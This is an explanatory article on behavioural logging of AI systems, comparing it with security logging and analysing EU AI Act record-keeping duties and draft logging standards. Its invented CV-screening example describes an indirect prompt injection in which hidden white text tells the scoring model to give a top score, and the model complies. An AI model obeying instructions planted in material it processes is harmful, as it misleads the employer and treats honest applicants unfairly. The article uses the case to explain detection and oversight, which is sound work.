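# Behavioural logging for AI systems: recording unexpected outputs and the inputs that trigger them

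## What a behavioural log records that a security log does not

A behavioural log records an AI system's inputs, outputs, configuration and human corrections. The organisation that runs the system keeps the log so that people can later judge how the system behaved and work out why. Most organisations already keep a security log, which records technical events such as logins, errors and network connections to help them detect and investigate attacks and faults. A security log usually leaves out an AI system's outputs, so it can look normal while those outputs go wrong. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

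Behavioural logging takes its basic vocabulary from computer security. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset, such as a server, an application or a cloud service. A log entry holds the information about one event, and a log is a collection of entries.

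Expected behaviour is the standard for judging a system's outputs, which can be a written rule, a reference period or a set of reference answers. A deviation is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that departs from expected behaviour by more than the system's normal variation. The triggering input is the part of the system's input (a prompt, a document, a tool result, a setting) without which the deviation would not have occurred, or would have been much rarer.

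### An invented example

Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to screen CVs (the example and its figures are invented). The assistant handles 2,000 applications a day and gives each a score out of 100. Based on the scores, it rejects 30% (600 a day), refers 50% (1,000) to a person and shortlists 20% (400). It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to produce text in response to a prompt. The employer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, list the job requirements and explain how to score applications against them.

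A job applicant adds a sentence to her CV in white type on a white background, so a recruiter who opens the file doesn't see it. The sentence tells any automated reader that she meets every requirement and should receive a top score. Software extracts it with the rest of the CV and passes it to the model in the same stream of text as the employer's instructions, with no firm barrier between them. Security specialists call this technique indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that the system will process, without logging in to anything. The CV scores 91 and goes on the shortlist. The next day a recruiter reads it, finds that the applicant lacks a licence the job requires, and moves her to the reject group.

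The two logs then contain the following.

| | Security log | Behavioural log |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 2026-03-10T09:14:07.212Z | 2026-03-10T09:14:09.108Z |
| Request identifier | 7f3a-0192 | 7f3a-0192 |
| Origin | Careers portal's service account, authenticated, from its usual address | Application 48817 |
| Input | No entry | Full text of the CV, including the white sentence |
| Result | Status code 200 (success), response in 1.9 seconds | Score 91, shortlist |
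| Configuration | No entry | Model version 4.2, system prompt version 17 |
| Follow-up | No entry | 11 March: recruiter changes shortlist to reject, reason "no licence" |

Everything in the security log is accurate. The careers portal sent the request and had permission to do so, and the assistant answered at its normal speed. An analyst would find no fault in that column.

The behavioural log records the fault but does not yet explain it. A strong CV might also score 91, and recruiters disagree with the assistant for many reasons. To show that the white sentence was the triggering input, someone has to run the same CV with and without it, using the same model and prompt, and check whether the score is lower without it. The entry makes this test possible because it contains the CV text and the version numbers of the model and prompt.

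### What security teams conventionally record

Most of the fields in the employer's security log appear in *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain and six other countries. Its list covers an accurate timestamp, ideally to the millisecond, the type of event, identifiers for the device and the session, source and destination addresses, a status code, the response time, the user where appropriate, and a unique event identifier. It also includes the command that a user executed, which is the closest item to an AI system's input and shows that security logs sometimes hold content. However, a command has a fixed meaning to the computer that runs it, whereas nobody can say in advance how a sentence in a CV will affect a score.

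ASD's ACSC also ranks the sources worth logging on an office network. Critical systems and data come first, followed by internet-facing services and identity management servers. User application logs come eleventh of sixteen. An employer could reasonably put a store of thousands of CVs in the top category because someone might steal them, regardless of how good the scores are.

NIST's draft guidance is more general. Scarfone and Souppaya give no fixed list of fields because, they say, needs vary too much between organisations. Instead, they ask organisations to decide, for each source, which events to log or leave out, what data each entry should carry, how to synchronise clocks, and whether the log might capture passwords, access tokens or personal information. They warn that more data is not necessarily better, but note that some organisations keep nearly everything for a short time in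 case they need it. The draft also asked reviewers whether new technologies, including generative AI, might change how organisations plan their logging. According to the project page, NIST's *Log Management* (2021), NIST was still working through the comments in November 2025, so the 2006 edition remains the latest final version.

The Australian-led field list came from a 2021 memorandum of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In May 2026, OMB rescinded that memorandum and issued *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026). The new memorandum describes what federal agencies must be able to do with their logs, such as determine which identity performed an operation, trace network connections, identify changes to privileges, and hunt for both known signs of compromise and anomalous activity. It presents AI as a tool that attackers use and as an aid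 to analysing logs, but its minimum requirements do not mention the outputs of an agency's own AI systems.

### How the two logs differ

NIST's definition of an event is wide enough to include a score for a CV. ASD's ACSC defines a cyber security event more narrowly, as an occurrence that indicates a possible breach of policy or failure of safeguards, or an unfamiliar situation that may matter for security. An ordinary CV score doesn't meet that definition, but it is the basic unit of a behavioural log, because unusual scores can't be identified without a record of ordinary ones. A behavioural log also covers changes in and around the system that could affect the scores. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes a draft European logging standard that separates changes in internal factors, such as performance or data, from changes in external ones, such as users or the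 environment. For the screening assistant, a drop in accuracy would be internal, and a university careers fair that brings in a thousand new graduates would be external.

Some security entries are suspicious on their own. A single line showing that somebody cleared a log or re-enabled a disabled administrator account is enough to start an inquiry, even if the explanation turns out to be innocent. A single behavioural entry seldom reveals a fault. The white sentence is an easy case, because a person who reads the entry will notice it. A fault is harder to notice if, for example, the supplier updates the model and the new version scores applicants with a career break four points lower than before. Each score remains plausible, and a recruiter who checks them one at a time will probably disagree no more than usual. The fault is visible only when someone compares several hundred applicants with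 a break to several hundred without, before and after the update.

Security teams and behavioural logging can both use signatures and statistics. (A signature is a pattern known from earlier attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file.) ASD's ACSC tells organisations to establish a baseline of normal account behaviour and network traffic and to look for departures from it, because attackers such as the hacking group Volt Typhoon may leave little for a signature to match. The group has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021 almost entirely with tools already present on its victims' machines, and it logs in with valid credentials. Signatures are also useful in a behavioural log. For example, an employer can search CVs for phrases that commonly appear in injected instructions, which will catch applicants who did not reword them.

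A security baseline describes accounts, machines and traffic, and by those measures the careers portal behaved on 10 March as it does every day. A behavioural baseline describes the content of the outputs, which here includes how many applicants are shortlisted each day. If each application had an independent 20% chance of reaching the shortlist, the daily total would average 400 with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 18. Ten extra candidates with manipulated CVs would fall within that normal variation, while a bad update that raised the shortlisting rate to 30% would add an obvious 200 candidates a day. A daily count is therefore a reasonable alarm for broad changes but nearly useless against a single clever applicant. The employer will catch that applicant only through the text itself or the recruiter's correction.

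The employer has to save a language model's output when it occurs, because a later run may not produce it again. Conventional software generally returns the same result for the same input in the same state, so an engineer can often reproduce a fault from the input and the version number. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it commonly picks among the likely fragments at random. The same CV might score 71 in the morning and 74 in the afternoon with nothing wrong, so one rerun proves little. If removing the white sentence lowers the score by three points, that could be chance, but a fall of forty points across ten reruns could not plausibly be.

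A behavioural log needs different readers from a security log. Scarfone and Souppaya list system administrators, security administrators, incident responders, application developers and auditors among those who work with logs. Most of them can tell whether a login is suspicious, but few can tell whether an applicant for a nursing post deserved a score of 91, so the employer needs someone who knows the job to judge that. Recruiters also contribute to the behavioural log, because each correction they make becomes an entry. If a hurried recruiter accepts whatever the assistant suggests, the record looks the same as if the recruiter had agreed.

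A behavioural log can also hold more sensitive content than a security log. Security logs contain some personal data, such as user names and network addresses, and sometimes a password recorded by accident. The conventional advice is to record sensitive data only with a good reason and to restrict access to it. The screening assistant's behavioural log contains such data by design: whole CVs, with names, addresses, employment histories and perhaps an illness that explains a gap, each next to a judgement of the person. At 2,000 applications a day, it would hold 730,000 after a year. Protecting this data conflicts with tracing unexpected outputs, because a security team that follows its usual habits and strips free text from the log will also strip out the white sentence. The employer would then have a record of a score of 91 but no means of finding out where it came from.

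### Output monitoring in security guidance for AI

Security guidance written for AI has started to cover outputs, though so far in fairly weak language. The clearest example is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted as a European Standard in December 2025. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters a lot in the section on monitoring.

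Under the standard, organisations that run AI systems *shall* log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigate incidents and repair vulnerabilities. They *should* analyse those logs to check that models continue to produce the desired outputs, and to detect anomalies or unexpected behaviour over time. On a strict reading, the employer could meet the requirement by logging what recruiters and software do, without examining the scores. The standard also does not define "system actions", so it is unclear whether a score counts as one.

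Other provisions of the standard come closer to a behavioural log. Developers shall create an audit trail that covers the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts. They should also log changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works, so the employer would know that version 17 of its prompt was in use on 10 March. Both developers and operators should watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour *that could affect security*. That qualification is understandable in a security standard, but it leaves out harmful changes that don't affect security. If a model quietly marks down people with career breaks, that is a serious problem for the employer and a worse one for the applicants, but no attacker is involved and the system may still be secure.

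American federal guidance appears to have moved further in 2026. The OMB memorandum instructed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a more detailed Logging Reference Architecture, which CISA published in August. According to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, CISA tells agencies to log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs and the decisions and actions of AI agents, with enough context to distinguish expected behaviour from prompt manipulation. That would amount to most of a behavioural log. Barmettler writes for Swish, a company that sells assessments of readiness for these rules, so this reading deserves some caution. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, a Help Net Security article on the same document, discusses AI only as a tool for analysing logs.

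### Joining the two logs

Neither log can replace the other. The injected CV shows in the behavioural log but leaves no trace in the security log. A stolen account is easier to spot in the security log. Suppose someone obtains a recruiter's password, signs in at two in the morning and moves twelve friends from the reject group to the shortlist. The behavioural log records twelve corrections under an experienced recruiter's name. They look like good human judgement, and because the employer uses corrections to judge whether the assistant works, they also count as evidence that it was too harsh. The security log records a login at an odd hour from an unfamiliar device. The login succeeded because the password was right, but ASD's ACSC notes that a successful login may still come from a thief.

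A harder case needs both logs. An intruder takes over an administrator's account and edits the system prompt to favour graduates of one college. Scores shift from the next application onward. The behavioural log shows that the shift began with prompt version 18, but this could be an ordinary mistake by the team that maintains the prompt. The security log shows an unusual login to the administrator's account but does not record scores. Only someone who can connect the login to the edit, and the edit to the scores, will recognise the attack.

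Shared identifiers connect the two logs. When an application arrives, the portal creates a request identifier and passes it to every component that handles the application, and each component writes it into its own log. In the invented example, 7f3a-0192 appears in both columns, so an investigator who starts from the odd score can find the matching network request in seconds. A session identifier similarly links a recruiter's correction to the login behind it. The employer has to set up these identifiers before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reliably add them to old entries.

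Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time. If 2,000 applications arrive in a day, they are about 43 seconds apart on average, which leaves some room for error, but in the last hour before a deadline the portal might receive one every three seconds. If one system's clock is then five seconds slow, the investigator will match CVs to the wrong requests. Time zones cause larger errors, as when one system keeps local summer time and another does not. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends Coordinated Universal Time in a single format across all systems, with synchronised time servers, and OMB requires federal agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. Accurate clocks are necessary even with perfect identifiers, because an identifier shows that two entries belong together but not which events came first. The investigator also has to know whether the administrator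 logged in before the prompt was edited, and whether the edit came before the scores changed.

Software suppliers have begun to recommend joining logs in this way. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* advises customers to capture prompts and completions (a completion is the model's reply) and to export network traffic logs, so that analysts can correlate the two. It also advises sending the AI logs to a central workspace, which is convenient but may not be wise for a log full of CVs. The employer can instead keep the logs separate, each with its own readers, and let an authorised investigator follow an identifier from one to the other. OMB accepts decentralised storage for federal security logs if the agency's central security team can readily access them.

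## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Among the systems it permits, it places the strictest duties on high-risk ones, including automatic logging. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment, education and credit, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device.

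CV screening falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study how the Act applies to such a system.

The Act divides obligations between a provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the invented example, if a software company built the screening assistant on another firm's language model and sells it as its own product, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Punzi and colleagues point out that the company that builds a model into a high-risk system is responsible for that system's compliance, even if it can find out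 little about the model.

An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer probably becomes a provider if it writes a CV-scoring prompt for a general chatbot, but probably not if it lists its job requirements in a product sold for screening.

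### When the duties begin

The logging duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including CV screening, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set the requirements for them and list the obligations of providers and deployers. The recitals cite delays in technical standards and in the appointment of national authorities as the reasons.

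Secondary sources give various dates for this amendment, mostly because they refer to different steps. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

For Annex I products, the Commission may also limit several articles of the Act, including those on logging and log retention, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

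Systems already on the market have longer to comply, and some may never have to. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the operators of such a system only if its design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. Public authorities are an exception and must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A European Commission FAQ (2025) gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but the amendment has moved both the cut-off and the start of the high-risk rules. A system counts as already on the market if the provider first supplied that type and model in the EU before the cut-off. The employer's assistant was already scoring CVs in March 2026, so another employer could buy the same product in 2029 and, if the design had not changed, still get no Article 12 logging with it.

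Software of this kind seldom stays the same for three years. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", a term that also appears in Article 12. Replacing the underlying language model might well qualify, while correcting a spelling mistake on a menu would not. Many updates fall somewhere between. The Commission is preparing guidelines on the subject, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange information.

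### Article 12, clause by clause

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, has three paragraphs. The first requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. A recruiter's handwritten notes would not meet this requirement because they are not automatic, and neither would a log that works only during a pilot project. The Act does not define "event", so it is less clear that a CV score counts as one than it is under NIST's broad definition.

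The phrase "technically allow" makes Article 12 a rule about how the provider builds the system. Read literally, it does not require anyone to switch the logging on, but an employer that left it off could hardly carry out the monitoring that other articles require.

Article 12(2) sets the amount of logging. The logs must give a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose, which for the screening assistant is to sort job applicants. Traceability, another term that the Act leaves undefined, is best understood as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning at a given time. To achieve it, the system must be able to record events relevant to:

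- situations that may lead to a risk under Article 79(1) or to a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, under Article 72
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use, under Article 26(5)

Article 79(1) concerns risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment (its demonstration that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. A log can show that model version 4.3 replaced 4.2 on a certain morning, but someone has to read the conformity assessment to learn whether the provider had planned for the change.

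Article 12(3) contains the Act's only list of minimum log content, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. The log must record when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include input data from searches that found no match, so an investigator could trace a false match but might not be able to trace a missed one. A comparable rule for CV screening would keep the shortlisted applications but not the 600 a day that the assistant rejects.

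### How far the purposes reach outputs

The three purposes in Article 12(2) support a duty to record outputs fairly well. Any such duty has to come from them, because Article 12 does not contain the word "output" and the Act does not use the words "output deviation".

In the earlier example, a model update lowers the scores of applicants with a career break by four points. More women than men take such breaks, so the lower scores could amount to indirect sex discrimination, which is a risk to fundamental rights. Identifying that risk requires comparing ordinary scores from before and after the update, so a log that omits them seems to fail the first purpose.

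The second purpose also supports recording the system's scores. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which for a scoring system means data on its scores. The third purpose gives less support, because the employer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions cover only outages and response times, a log of these would arguably be enough for that purpose.

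A duty to keep whole inputs is harder to derive from the Act. The provider might store each score with a few facts from the CV, such as years of experience, licences and the length of any gaps, and argue that this serves all three purposes. Such a log would expose the career-break problem but would miss the applicant who hid an instruction in white type, because its designers would not have thought to include a field for hidden text.

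Article 12 also does not define expected behaviour, so it does not settle when a score becomes a deviation, and it does not require the log to explain one. Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the provider of an agent (a model that acts in several steps by calling tools) can log enough for risk detection and post-market monitoring and still be unable to tell which document search, tool call or model step decided a contested case. Annex IV requires a description of how the software components fit together, but this covers the system in general, is drawn up before anyone uses it, and contains nothing about individual cases.

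On the most defensible reading, Article 12(2) requires a record of ordinary outputs, with enough information about inputs and versions to compare those outputs. It does not clearly require enough information to find the input that triggered an unexpected output.

### Who owes what

Once the system has produced a log, other articles govern who keeps it and who may use it.

| Duty | Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the employer) | Article |
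|---|---|---|---|
| Logging capability | Builds it into the system | None | 12 |
| Instructions | Explains how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Uses the system as instructed | 13, 26(1) |
| Retention | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | 19(1), 26(6) |
| Retention by financial institutions | Keeps the logs among its financial-services records | Keeps the logs among its financial-services records | 19(2), 26(6) |
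| Access for authorities | Gives access to the logs it controls, on a reasoned request | Cooperates with the authorities | 21(2), 26(12) |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data under a written plan | Watches the system in use and reports risks | 72, 26(5) |
| Serious incidents | Reports and investigates | Informs the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | 73, 26(5) |
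| Explanation | None | Explains the decision to the affected person | 86 |

The retention duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the assistant runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the CV text and the scores, while the employer holds the recruiters' corrections in separate recruitment software. The Act requires both to keep logs that the AI system generates automatically, and a correction made in other software may not count as one. In that case the duty would not cover the 11 March entry, in which a recruiter rejected the applicant without a licence, although it is the clearest sign that something went wrong. The provider's supplier may hold further records of how the model ran. The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and the provider could use that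 agreement to secure notice of model updates.

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs, but the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other law, particularly data protection law, may change it. At 2,000 applications a day, six months of logs comes to about 365,000 entries, and the entry for 10 March 2026 could be deleted on 10 September. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years, twenty times as long, as Mahale notes. An inspector in 2030 could study the assistant's design but might find nothing about application 48817. Some employers may not keep logs for even six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how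 to retrieve its logs.

If EU financial-services law regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution keeps its AI logs as part of the documentation that law requires, whether it is a provider or a deployer. A deployer also fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with that law's governance rules, according to the text of Article 26 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The wording depends on the type of institution and not on how it uses the system, so it appears to cover a bank that screens CVs as well as one that scores loans. Mahale doubts that financial record-keeping is detailed enough to trace the cause of an output, since it was designed for other purposes.

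To see the logs, an authority sends the provider a reasoned request under Article 21(2). An equality body that suspects discrimination can apply to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act), which can then request documentation from the provider or the employer. If the software company or a sister company had also developed the language model, the Commission's AI Office would take over supervision of the provider. The AI Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Much of the national enforcement system is not yet in place. After the amendment's publication, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a contact point.

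### Monitoring, incidents and explanations

Under Articles 26(5) and 72, the employer is meant to monitor the assistant at work and pass what it learns to the provider, which can compare several customers. If the employer has reason to think that the assistant endangers fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. This monitoring might reveal the career-break problem, though a small employer may have too few applicants to notice a difference of four points. The provider has a better chance of noticing it with data from twenty customers, provided it receives the logs.

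Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a screening system could qualify.

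This rule makes it risky to test a fix on the live system. Suppose the provider suspects system prompt version 18 and overwrites it with version 19. If scores return to normal, the suspicion was probably right, but nobody else can examine version 18 because it no longer exists. The provider could instead save the prompt, the settings and the affected CVs, then rerun the CVs on a separate copy of the system. The language model is harder to preserve because its supplier may withdraw a version on its own schedule. The Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote.

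Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale notes that neither element covers how the system produced its output. The deployer also usually knows less about the system's internals than the provider does.

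The employer could answer many such requests from a small log. It might tell a rejected applicant that the assistant gave her CV a score of 38, that scores at this level lead to rejection without a recruiter's review, and that the job required a licence her CV did not mention. For this, the employer needs her score, the rules in force that day and a record of whether a person looked at the application. But Article 86 sets no deadline for requests, so if she writes in the seventh month, the employer may have lawfully deleted these records.

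### Duties that formally began before the logging duty

Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in Chapter IX of the Act, and the postponement affects only parts of Chapter III. Mahale concludes that Articles 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but that the logging duty does not apply until 2 December 2027. On this view, for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation and providers must investigate serious incidents, but nobody has to keep the records needed for those explanations and investigations.

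Mahale is right about the dates. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendment does not change the dates of any provisions it does not address.

In practice, though, these articles probably bind nobody yet, because they all concern high-risk systems and Article 6, the provision that makes a system high-risk, has been postponed. According to a working paper of the Council of the European Union, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. The working paper is not binding, and a court could in theory decide that being listed in Annex III is enough to make a system high-risk. That reading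 would be strained, because Annex III takes its legal effect from Article 6.

The exemption for existing systems leads to the same result on its own. If the assistant rejects someone in March 2027, it was already in service before December 2027, so Article 111(2) exempts its operators from nearly the whole Act, including Articles 73 and 86, unless the design changes significantly after the high-risk rules start to apply. The sixteen-month mismatch therefore makes little practical difference. The exemption is likely to cause more trouble, because it has no end date for private companies and removes both the logging duty and the right to an explanation.

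The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The 600 applicants whom the assistant rejects each day without a recruiter's involvement are obvious candidates for it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc.

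### Should the provider decide what to log?

For every Annex III use except remote biometric identification, the provider decides what its logs contain, as long as they serve the purposes in Article 12(2). Mahale considers this a gap because authorities have a right to access the logs, but the company under investigation chose how detailed to make them. Mahale also thinks the Commission's request for a technical standard on logging does little to help, because it requires the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12 but adds nothing to those elements. The draft standards could still add the missing detail.

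BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) calls for explanations under Article 86 that let people challenge decisions effectively. Such explanations would be difficult to give from a log that showed only that the system had been running.

Others would call the same freedom proportionate. High-risk uses range from exam marking to border control, and a single list of log fields to suit them all would be either very short or full of irrelevant items. In 2026 lawmakers added flexibility by withdrawing the Commission's power to impose a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, on the grounds that providers should be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen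 Problem* that even this reform was mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. On that view, compulsory log fields would add to an already excessive burden.

Proportionality is a good reason to let the detail vary, but not to have no minimum at all. For the screening assistant, a basic entry could hold the time, the model and prompt versions, the score and the recruiter's decision. At about 300 bytes per application, six months of entries would take up about 110 megabytes. Anyone reading the log could then spot a sudden change in scores and see which version was running.

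The case for a compulsory minimum weakens as the minimum becomes more demanding. Mahale proposes a specification whose higher levels would let an investigator rerun one step of an agent's work with the original randomness held fixed. No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates are based on reasoning rather than measurement. A system that scores a CV in a single step would not need most of what it requires. Storing the full text of each CV would be more useful for such a system, though it would intrude more on applicants' privacy.

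As the Act stands, the employer bears much of the risk if the log records too little. It has to monitor the assistant and explain its decisions using records whose contents the provider chose. Punzi and colleagues describe a similar dependence of the provider on the model's supplier, and warn that missing information from the supplier can leave the deployer unable to oversee the system properly. Before signing a contract, the employer can ask for a sample log entry and check whether it contains enough information to answer a rejected applicant.

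## What the draft logging standards add

Two draft standards go into more detail than Article 12 about what an AI system should log. ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft, gives general technical requirements for logging, and prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) ties those requirements to the Act. Neither was final in late 2026, so any of their wording could still change.

### What a harmonised standard does

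The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request. The Commission assesses each standard and, if it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), or M/613, covers ten areas, including record-keeping.

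Harmonised standards are voluntary. The software company behind the screening assistant could design its own logging, but it would have to argue that the logging satisfies Article 12 without the presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, so a logging standard would not help the company answer a complaint about its training data. M/613 requires each standard to include an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act and lists relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

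Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, had completed the whole procedure by October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

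### How the two drafts divide the work

In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) traces the division to the Vienna Agreement, under which the international standards body ISO and its European counterpart CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. ISO writes the technical specification, and the European document fits it into EU law. Substantial modifications are a concept of EU law, so the European draft adds a rule on them that the international draft lacks.

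A provider will probably need both documents, because the European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of its content part of the draft's requirements. The draft also refers to EN 18286 and to prEN 18228, an unfinished standard on risk management. M/613 discourages long chains of references. A clause that only points to another standard must not be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other standard addresses.

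ISO/IEC 24970 and the Act don't use quite the same vocabulary. In ISO/IEC 24970, an "AI provider" is any organisation whose products or services use AI. A recruitment agency that buys the screening assistant and screens CVs for its clients would be an AI provider under the standard, but normally a deployer under the Act. M/613 gives priority to the Act's definitions.

Older descriptions of prEN 18229-1 can also mislead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), published in April, describes it as a standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed three separate parts, the first covering only logging.

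### Status in late 2026

ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. National bodies finished voting on the 2025 draft in February 2026, and Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. It had apparently not been published by late October. DIN, the German standards institute, gives the title as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but offers only the 2025 draft. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes every requested standard except the one on quality management as still under development.

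prEN 18229-1 went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and Mahale gives 20 August as the closing date. The catalogue of a standards seller, in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. The same seller's page for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, lists 14 June 2027.

Those dates leave little time. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, a logging standard published on 30 May would take legal effect around the start of September 2027, three months before the logging duty begins for CV screening. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed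 up the work. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, before either planned publication date, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it.

Both drafts are for sale, and the free samples contain only part of the text. The sample of ISO/IEC 24970 ends in the rules on timestamps, and the sample of prEN 18229-1 ends in the first row of a table on levels of traceability. The only free public sources on the later clauses are tables of contents and summaries. The final texts may be easier to obtain, because people may be able to request them from the EU institutions. M/613 notes that in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

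### Three groups of logging conditions

ISO/IEC 24970 lists logging conditions, which cause the system to write an entry. The draft calls them "triggers", but they are not the same as triggering inputs. The headings of the 2025 draft divide the conditions into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of those requests, and the transmission of user information
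- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, and logging that supports audits of model development
- **Human oversight:** manual interventions and audits

The items on user requests and their outcomes matter most for a behavioural log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the operation group as routine system activity. For the screening assistant, that would mean one entry when an application arrives and another when the assistant scores it, even if nothing looks wrong. Readers have to infer a duty to record ordinary outputs from the purposes of logging in Article 12. The draft lists outcomes explicitly, but its headings don't show whether recording every outcome is required or only recommended.

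The earlier clauses support the broader reading. They describe a log entry as capturing an input, an output or a decision, among other things, and give a model's prediction as an example of a timestamped event. A CV score fits that description.

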